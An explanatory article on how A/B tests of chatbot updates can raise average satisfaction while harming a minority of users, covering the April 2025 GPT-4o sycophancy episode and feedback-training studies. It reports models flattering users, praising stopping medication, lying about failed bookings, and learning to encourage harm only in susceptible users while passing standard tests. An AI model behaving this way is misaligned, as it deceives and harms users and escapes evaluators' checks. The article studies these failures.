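# How a chatbot update can raise average satisfaction while harming some users more

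## What an update experiment measures and what an average leaves out

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies. The company behind the chatbot occasionally updates it by replacing the model with a new version. To decide whether to release an update, companies commonly run an A/B test, in which they give the new version to a random sample of users, keep other users on the old version, and compare the two groups' average ratings and usage. This is a good way to find out whether users on the whole prefer the new version. But the average can rise while the new version serves a few people much worse, such as people in a mental health crisis. Harm that falls mostly on a small share of users or conversations is called concentrated harm.

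### From training to rollout

OpenAI replaced or revised ChatGPT's everyday model four times between early May and early August 2026, judging by the versions that appear in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company's safety report on the August update.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after withdrawing an update, is the fullest public account of how a chatbot update is trained and tested. Engineers start from a model that has already learned from general text and train it further, first on examples of good replies and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, each reply is given a set of scores, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The company then runs offline evaluations, which test the model on prepared prompts, without live users, in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Staff who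 know the intended behaviour well also talk to the model. Safety evaluations follow, and a bad result on some of them can block the launch. After these checks, a small share of real users gets the new version in an A/B test.

If the test goes well, the company extends the update to everyone, often in stages. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes this practice at LinkedIn, where an average experiment took four stages of about six days each to reach all users. The early stages limit the damage if something is broken, but they give imprecise measurements because few users have the new version. If a share q of all users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). This value is 4 when half the users have the new version and about 21 when 5% do, so the margin of error is roughly 2.3 times as wide at 5% as at 50%.

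LinkedIn sometimes also kept a few users on the old version for more than a month to see whether an effect lasted. Chatbot companies find this harder. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) notes that enterprise platforms often cannot keep a control group on an old model, because maintaining it costs money and splits the user experience. A company may then have no comparison group for studying a harm that takes months to develop, such as growing dependence on the chatbot.

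### What the experiment records

OpenAI's account lists three kinds of evidence from its A/B tests: thumbs up or down, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. All three measure how satisfied people are with the answers.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), published by Meta, describes the models behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team ran an A/B test for every model update, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old, and read the result after one week. They judged each update by two averages. "Engagement breadth" is the share of periods in the week in which a user engaged, averaged over users. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of engagement among those who engaged at all, so a user who gives up on the chatbot entirely is left out of depth and counts only in breadth. Seven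 of the eight models released after the public launch raised both averages, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Neither average included a measure of harm. The team checked safety separately, requiring each model to pass automated tests and an adversarial review before release and using classifiers to screen live conversations.

Satisfaction signals also shape an update before any experiment begins. The same Meta team trained models to predict whether a user would keep chatting within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, and used the predictions to help select training examples. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta chooses which candidate versions of an assistant get a week of scarce experiment traffic. It presents an offline score built around a classifier that predicts whether a user will return within six hours. On 113 later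 comparisons from eight A/B tests, the full score never predicted the wrong direction for a significant result. The score forecasts well, but this means candidates can reach the experiment because people are likely to return to them, and the experiment then measures whether people use them more. If a version increases return visits in a way that is bad for some users, neither step is likely to catch it.

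### One user and the average user

Take one user, call her i, and one outcome: her satisfaction over the test week, on a scale from 0 to 1. Statisticians assign her two potential outcomes. Y_i(0) is what her satisfaction would be on the old version and Y_i(1) what it would be on the new one. Her individual treatment effect (ITE) is the difference between them:

ITE_i = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

The update's effect on a user is the difference between her outcome on the new version and her outcome on the old one. If it is negative, the update leaves her worse off on that outcome. Nobody can observe this effect, since she spends the week on only one version. Kallus (2022) points out in *What's the Harm?* that a company can never know whether a user who quit under version B would have stayed under version A. In a side-by-side comparison, one person sees both replies, and her choice shows which she prefers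 at that moment, but not how her week would have gone on the other version.

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of the ITE over all users. Writing E[...] for that mean,

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The second equality makes A/B tests possible. The mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, so the experimenter does not need both outcomes for the same person. Random assignment makes each group a fair sample of all users. The average in the group with the new version therefore estimates E[Y(1)], the average in the other group estimates E[Y(0)], and the difference between them estimates the ATE.

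There is no such shortcut for counting the people whose ITE is negative. Kallus gives the example of a test in which half the users click under each version, so the ATE is zero. The test would give the same two averages whether the change affected nobody or turned half of all users from non-clickers into clickers and the other half from clickers into non-clickers.

Between the single user and the whole population lies the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the mean effect among users who share given characteristics:

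CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X stands for user characteristics recorded before the test, such as age, past usage or usual topics, and x stands for particular values of them. A segment is a group of users defined by such a characteristic. In the simplest case, an analyst estimates a segment's CATE by comparing its members on the new version with its members on the old one. Estimation gets harder when X contains many characteristics. A CATE is still an average, so the update can affect people in the same segment differently.

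Now divide all users into segments so that everyone belongs to exactly one. If segment s holds a share w_s of the users, then

ATE = w_1 × CATE_1 + w_2 × CATE_2 + ... + w_k × CATE_k

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average of the segment effects, weighted by segment size. The weights don't account for how badly off the people in a segment were to begin with, or how much a bad answer could harm them. The formula also assumes the same mix of users under both versions. When the mix differs, the overall average can rise even though satisfaction falls in every segment, or the reverse, which is called Simpson's paradox.

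Suppose an update raises satisfaction by 0.02 for 99% of users and lowers it by 0.50 for the remaining 1%.

| Segment | Share of users | Effect on satisfaction | Contribution to the ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who gain | 0.99 | +0.02 | +0.0198 |
| Users who lose | 0.01 | −0.50 | −0.0050 |
| All users | 1.00 | | +0.0148 |

The mean rises by 0.0148, so the company would ship the update if it went by the mean. But each user in the harmed 1% loses 0.50, which is 25 times the 0.02 that everyone else gains. Even if each harmed user fell from 1 to 0, the largest drop the scale allows, the mean would still rise by 0.0098. With losses of 0.50, the harmed share would have to reach about 3.8% before the mean stopped rising. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly audience at 1 billion, so 1% would be 10 million people.

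### Three ways to miss the harm

A test can miss harm concentrated among some users because the team didn't measure the outcome that got worse, measured it but looked only at the average, or looked at the right group of users but couldn't distinguish the harm from chance. The remedy for one of these problems does little for the others, so it matters which one occurred.

Harm that a test doesn't measure is the hardest kind to notice from its results. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, did well in its A/B test, but OpenAI later conceded that the test had lacked the right signals for that behaviour. Testing ten times as many users would have estimated more precisely how much people liked the model, and splitting their ratings by age or topic would have shown who liked it most, but neither would have counted the replies that encouraged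 a bad decision. To count them, someone has to define the bad behaviour and have people or a grading model look for it in conversations from both test groups.

In the worked example, the harm appears in the recorded outcome but is lost in the average. Breaking the result down by group would reveal it. Suppose the test has 10,000 users on each version, so that about 100 in each group belong to the harmed 1%, and individual satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference in average satisfaction between those two sets of 100 users then has a standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, of about 0.04. The loss of 0.50 is about twelve times that, so it would be easy to detect in a separate comparison of these users. But the company would need to know which users to compare, and it may have no record of who is in crisis or otherwise at risk.

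Published results tend not to be broken down by user or topic. In November 2025, xAI moved a growing share of its live traffic to a new version of its chatbot Grok over two weeks and ran blind comparisons between the old and new versions throughout. The launch announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), reports the outcome as a single preference rate of 64.78% for the new model. The remaining third or so of comparisons could be spread evenly across users or come mostly from particular people or topics. A preference rate also counts slight and strong preferences equally.

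Noise can also hide harm, even from an analyst who examines exactly the right segment. If the harmed 1% in the same imaginary test had lost 0.05 instead of 0.50, the loss would be only 1.2 standard errors, and the analyst would have no good grounds for calling it real. Harm from rare events is even harder to detect. Suppose 100,000 people use each version, and 10 get a dangerous reply from the old one and 15 from the new one. The rate is 50% higher with the new version, but chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two counts by about 5.

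During A/B tests of its GPT-5.1 models, OpenAI measured how often they gave undesired replies in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. This was the right outcome to measure, in the right conversations. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that such replies were so rare, and the tests so small, that the measurements had "wide error bars". GPT-5.1 Instant looked worse on emotional reliance than the previous month's version, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released it and said it would keep investigating.

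More users or a longer test will shrink the error, but will also expose more people to a version that may be harming them. The other remedy is to test rare conversations deliberately rather than wait for them to occur. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that because the relevant conversations are so uncommon, it does not rely on measurements of real usage alone and also runs offline tests made up of especially difficult ones.

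Tests with simulated users and experiments with real users can give different results. Before the August 2026 update, OpenAI tested the new GPT-5.6 Sol in long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users. The share of replies on self-harm that complied with its safety policy fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1%, so violations tripled. The decline was statistically significant. Yet in the online experiment with real users, the company observed no increase in undesired replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. Three months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had also reported no increase among real users, after a smaller decline on simulated conversations about emotional reliance that was not statistically significant.

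Simulated users who press the model hard may exaggerate a weakness that seldom matters in practice. Or the weakness may matter, and the experiment was too small to show it, just as a difference between 15 dangerous replies and 10 would not have stood out. The August report gives no margin of error for the online result, so an outsider cannot tell how large an increase the experiment could have detected. OpenAI said it would look into the discrepancy after launch.

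## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company had no adequate measure of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them whether or not that helps them. The new version did well in its A/B test and reached all users on Friday 25 April, but it was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it the following Monday. By November 2025, OpenAI was counting undesired replies about mental health in its A/B tests.

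### Several changes at once

OpenAI often tests small changes to a model's training separately and then combines them into one new version. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

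One change in the update added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that users give ChatGPT's replies. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

An invented example shows how this can happen even when each change passes its own test. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank reply's total is 0.7 − 0.2w and the flattering reply's is 0.5 + 0.3w. Training favours the frank reply as long as w is below 0.4. Suppose w starts at 0 and three changes each raise it by 0.15. Any one of them alone would leave the frank reply ahead, but all three bring w to 0.45, and training then favours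 the flattering reply.

OpenAI had trained on users' preferences before. A Wall Street Journal article that To Vima reprinted in February 2026 describes how researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post by ziyunli, quotes another Journal article reporting that early versions trained heavily on such signals did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning.

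OpenAI then judged the April update in an A/B test, partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices, the same kinds of feedback it had used to train the update. A model trained to win approval will probably get it, so the update's success in the test was weak evidence that its replies were good for people.

### The test and the decision

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure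 for the company.

OpenAI wrote that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but did not disclose how large the groups were, how long the test ran, how large the effect was or how each type of user responded. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, listed what outsiders still did not know three months later, including which safety metrics the company used, what score a model needed for release and who had approved this one.

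The offline tests generally looked good too. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was one of OpenAI's published rules for its models. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether malicious users could get harmful help. They also covered questions about suicide and health, but a model could pass every test and still agree too readily with someone who sincerely wanted advice.

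Staff who talked to the model did notice a problem. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish in validating the user. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI described the concerns more mildly, writing that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", that some were more concerned about tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy outside the formal tests. Neither establishes whether the people who approved the launch had heard a specific complaint or only a vague unease.

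OpenAI went ahead with the update because signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is fairly sympathetic. He points out that models often feel odd in testing for reasons that are hard to identify, and that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. OpenAI has also not said how often testers had disliked earlier versions that turned out fine, which would help in judging the decision. Still, the high ratings did not count against the testers' complaint that HH tried too hard to please, because such a model would be expected to get high ratings.

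### The withdrawal

Complaints began right away. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law collected more serious examples reported by users, including ChatGPT's praise for a decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

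That version, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written during the episode that the "last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", in a post reproduced by VentureBeat (2025). According to the Times, OpenAI did not roll back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

This also limits what the A/B test could have shown. The company probably compared HH with GG, in which case even a perfect measure of sycophancy would have captured only what HH added. A fault that builds up over several updates can look small in each comparison.

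### Who was harmed

The flattery reached everyone who used the model. The idea that the harm fell mostly on a few people is based on individual cases. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. By February 2026 a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. These harms were very severe, but the known cases are a tiny share of the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time of the update. More people were surely harmed than reached a reporter or a lawyer, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many more.

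Few of these cases are evidence about HH itself, which was the default for only about four days. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents have sued OpenAI over his suicide, died on 11 April, two weeks before the release, according to the newsletter AI Humanist. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o confirmed a man's belief that he was Jesus Christ, and cites an exchange from 28 March. Such cases are evidence about GPT-4o over many months and several versions, but without a comparison group they cannot show how many of the same people would have been in crisis with a less flattering model.

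Some people say GPT-4o helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. Altman said in October 2025 that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others harm. If both are right, GPT-4o helped some users and harmed others, and averaging the effects would hide the harm. But that judgement is about the model as a whole and does not establish what happened in the HH test.

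OpenAI had one good reason to look at heavy users separately. It had worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these findings came out in March 2025, the month before the update, and that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The finding does not prove that heavy use causes harm, since people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more. But OpenAI tracks how often people use ChatGPT, so it could have compared heavy users on HH with heavy users on the old version.

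### Why the test missed it

Such a comparison would probably not have stopped the launch, because the company would have been comparing the wrong outcome. Someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot comes back every day, which counts as a success in a metric based on return visits. Breaking the results down by usage might therefore have made HH look best among the people most at risk. This is the main reason to think the test failed because it did not measure what got worse, rather than because an average hid it.

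This fits OpenAI's conclusion that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, which the Times reporting also supports. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the release, had first given a somewhat different explanation. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later, but it would do little for someone who keeps enjoying it while it harms her. HH had also done well on daily return visits, which are already a longer-term measure than a thumbs up on a single reply.

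The sycophancy itself was probably not missed by chance, because it was so common that ordinary users noticed it over a weekend. Suppose excessive flattery appeared in 10% of conversations with the old version and 20% with the new one. Graders who read about 200 conversations from each version would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

An increase in crises would be harder to detect. If one user in 10,000 had a crisis during the test and the update doubled that rate, the same 80% chance of detecting the change would require roughly 235,000 users on each version. OpenAI describes its test group as small, so the test might well have missed such an increase even if OpenAI had been looking for it. Counting flattery is therefore more useful, because it is common enough that a rise can be detected long before a rise in hospital admissions.

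The average may also have hidden differences between users or topics. Lambert wonders whether the new version was a better assistant in most conversations and failed only in personal reflection and debate. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect, so two people asking the same question may have received quite different replies. A breakdown by topic would have shown whether users disliked HH in personal conversations or liked being flattered there. OpenAI could check this in its own data, but it has published no results by user group or topic.

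### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B test results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline tests and experiments, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. Georgetown Law noted that, by the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification of them.

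Later work by OpenAI researchers addresses the missing measurement by using AI judges to review many conversations for misbehaviour and its effect on the user. Users appeared unable to perceive some of the problems the judges found, so collecting more thumbs ratings would not reveal them.

OpenAI has kept using satisfaction signals alongside these checks. In August 2025, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, but that it still watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman then called in a memo for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal article that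 Low (2025) reposted in December.

The courts now face the question of whether OpenAI wanted a flattering model. Eight US states sued the company in October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they cite sycophancy as evidence of an effort to increase engagement and build dependency. Lambert argued in 2025 that the April release was a simple error of training and evaluation, and that the people who shape model behaviour at the leading companies were not thinking about retention. The HH episode is compatible with his view, because a company that picks the candidate people like best and return to most can end up with a flattering model without anyone intending it. The lawsuits may make the full results of the A/B test public, including how different groups of users responded to HH.

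## Why users who are harmed may rate the answers highly

Return visits can rise among the users an update harms, as may have happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices can also favor an answer that harms the user, because they record how she feels about it shortly after reading it.

### How ratings and harm come apart

Users often rate an answer before they see its effects. A user who asks for help with a message to an estranged sister can give the draft a thumbs up within seconds, send it, and learn only the next day that it made things worse. By then the user has little reason to go back and change the rating.

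Users never see some errors. People ask a chatbot medical questions because they don't know the answers, so a confident wrong answer can look as good as a confident right one. A failed action can also look successful if the user doesn't see it happen, as when a chatbot reports that it has booked a flight but the booking failed.

Other users may rate a harmful answer highly because it gives them what they asked for. A man who is trying to stop gambling, but badly wants to hear that one more ticket is fine, may reward a chatbot for saying so. He can see that the answer encourages him to gamble, and he likes it for that reason. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives all three of these reasons for misleading feedback, and adds that a few users may reward harmful answers on purpose to steer the model.

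A little algebra shows when a harmed user will give a higher rating. Suppose the new version's answers please her by an extra amount p and cost her an amount h, in the same units, and that she takes account of a fraction v of the cost when she rates. Then

change in her rating = p − v × h

change in her welfare = p − h

She is worse off if h is larger than p, but her rating still rises as long as v × h is smaller than p. With p = 0.2 and h = 0.5, she loses 0.3 overall, yet her rating rises if she takes account of less than 40% of the harm. Delays and invisible errors make v small. A strong wish for approval also makes v small, and it makes p large.

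Splitting the ratings by segment does not solve this, because each segment's ratings leave out the same part of the cost. In the earlier example where 1% of users lost 0.50, their losses at least pulled the average down. Here is an invented update where the harmed users push it up:

| Segment | Share of users | Thumbs up, old → new | Harmful replies, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily swayed users | 2% | 60% → 80% | 5% → 50% |
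| Other users | 98% | 70% → 71% | 1% → 1% |
| All users | 100% | 69.8% → 71.2% | 1.1% → 2.0% |

An analyst who broke down only the ratings by user segment would conclude that the update helped easily swayed users most, since their approval rose by 20 points. They account for more than a quarter of the rise in the overall average. The harm appears only in the last column, the rate of harmful replies, which requires a separate measurement. That rate also needs to be broken down by segment, because it rises by less than one percentage point overall but tenfold in the small segment of easily swayed users.

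### A model that learned whom to encourage

Williams and colleagues tested what a model would learn from ratings like these. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and behaved well in most of their settings. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad, as with a thumbs up or down. Many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message. KTO makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely, while limiting how much the model changes from the original.

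The team ran KTO in rounds. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and another AI model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The team trained the model on these examples with one pass of KTO, then used the updated model in the next round. Repetition matters because the model finds better-rated replies only through chance variation. If a slightly indulgent reply gets a high rating in one round, such replies become more common in the next, and the most indulgent of those get the highest ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

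There were four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations between them:

- In booking assistance, the chatbot's booking tool always failed and the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it.
- In action advice, the user was unsure about trying something risky, such as online gambling. Users who went ahead had a good experience at first and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
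- In political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.
- In therapy talk, users who badly wanted to drink, gamble, steal or use violence rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called this a "temporary loan" and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory.

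In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, since many people would rather hear a hard truth, so the team changed most of the therapy users so that they did not reward harmful encouragement. The model could read user profiles, which implied that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

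The model could get high ratings from both groups by encouraging mainly the susceptible users, so being a small minority did not protect them. Encouraging everybody would have lost the approval of the other 98%, and encouraging nobody would have missed the top ratings from the susceptible 2%. The majority rarely received the harmful replies, so its ratings did not count against them.

A profile that describes someone as gullible makes targeting easy, so the team tried other cues. In one version the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned to target people who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. In another version the openings were identical, so the model could tell users apart only from what they wrote later. With equal numbers of each kind, 75% of conversations with susceptible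 users were harmful, against 20% with the others. When the cues are poor, the model also harms some people who are likely to object, which should make the harm easier to notice. Good cues confine the harm to people who approve, and a chatbot that remembers a user's past conversations may have very good ones.

All the users in these experiments were simulated and followed the researchers' prompts. Their ratings were the only reward in the main experiments, whereas a company combines user ratings with many other signals. Williams and colleagues argue that the result still matters if a small share of real users reward harmful answers. They also found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, which are up to three times the size of the Llama model, so size alone doesn't explain it. But the experiment cannot show how many such users exist, or whether a weaker push from ratings would be enough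 to produce the same behaviour.

### What real users reward

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how real users rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, in *Who's in Charge?*. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic. They searched for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. They used the term "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows whether the harm occurred. An AI model graded this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case involving false beliefs, for example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.

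Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The team then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. This held for all three kinds and across topics, so it did not arise just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

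But users did not approve of everything that harmed them. In transcripts with signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the type of harm. Where users had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, ratings were still above average, and most of these users went on believing it. Ratings were well below average where users had sent a message or made a judgement that was not really their own. Many of these users expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In the formula above, v was no longer small because they had come to see the harm. The low ratings are encouraging, but they come only from people who returned to the same conversation after things went wrong, so they exclude anyone who regrets a message a week later and never reopens the chat.

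There are other reasons for caution. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less validating answer, and people who seek validation may give more thumbs-up ratings whatever the answer. Most users never rate anything, so those who do may be unusual. The AI grader also made mistakes. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a grade of moderate would pass for a conversation that a person considered mild.

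Random assignment addresses the concern that some people simply rate generously. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. Half of them got a version instructed to approve of what they had done, and the other half got one instructed to disapprove.

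People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live conversations they were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions. The approving chatbot also made live participants surer that they were in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale compared with the disapproving chatbot, and less willing to apologize or make amends, by 0.49 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read approving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

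Participants often described the approving chatbot as objective or fair. They did so about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving one, according to an earlier version of the paper under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). If users cannot tell flattery from an impartial opinion, asking them whether an answer was fair will not expose the problem. Part of the harm also falls on someone who never rates the answer, the friend or relative who doesn't get an apology.

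None of the traits that the team measured, including age, gender, personality and experience with AI, significantly changed how much people preferred the approving chatbot. A company that split its ratings by those traits would probably have found that every group preferred it. A small group of people could still respond much more strongly than the rest. If 2% of people were highly susceptible, the live experiment would have included about 16 of them, too few to stand out.

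The comparison probably exaggerates how much people like flattery itself. The disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and the experiments had no neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the preference may therefore be a dislike of being scolded. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been in the right in each quarrel, so some participants who felt no need to apologize may have been correct.

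### Warmth, sadness and errors

A company can also make a chatbot worse for some users by making it friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 conversations with people in a warmer style, telling it to keep the facts the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

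The warm models gave wrong answers an average of 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed deference to the chatbot. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. A test that used only the plain questions would therefore understate the increase in errors for sad users by more than a third.

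Any further training can damage a model, so the team also trained three models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so warmth is the likely cause of the extra errors. Telling a model to be warm through its system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

The study did not measure whether users liked the warm answers more, and one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments gives some reason to doubt that they did. It compared friendly, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones, and approving replies with critical ones. Style alone had no significant effect on ratings of quality or on willingness to return, while approval raised both. So there is good evidence that warmth training can add errors, especially in answers to sad users, but not that it would also raise those users' ratings.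 It might raise them indirectly, since the warm models agreed more often with false beliefs and people seem to like agreement.

The damage may also depend on how a company trains a model to be warm. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that warmth training made models easier to trick into harmful answers, and asked whether the training examples caused this. They rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, which reduced the problem in tests on four models. These tests measured resistance to deliberate attacks, so the remedy may not prevent the factual errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

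### Why standard tests and fixes fell short

Standard tests would have given little warning in either the feedback or the warmth experiments. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two measures of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even the models whose users had all rewarded bad replies often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models did about as well as the originals in mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often. On a test of general knowledge, only the smallest model got clearly worse. Tests like these mostly lack the details that set off the bad behaviour, such as a gullible user's profile or a remark about feeling sad.

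Extra safety training made the harm harder to detect. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into each round of KTO, up to 75% of the training data. The model remained harmful in therapy conversations, but its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved. A company that relied on those scores would have thought the problem was fixed.

A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies gave a less worrying result than the raw user ratings. Preference models score replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which replies the model scored highest. User ratings alone would suggest that choosing the top-scored replies would raise the rate of disempowering ones, but it neither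 raised nor lowered that rate by much.

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, though none of the four versions they tested was clearly best. In booking assistance, the filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy talk and political questions, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge had not removed.

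The judge was more useful for checking the finished model. It detected most of the harmful replies in therapy talk and political questions, where users had given high ratings. It did much worse on booking assistance and action advice, where the harm came from a subtle nudge or something the chatbot left out.

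## Finding vulnerable users and high-stakes conversations

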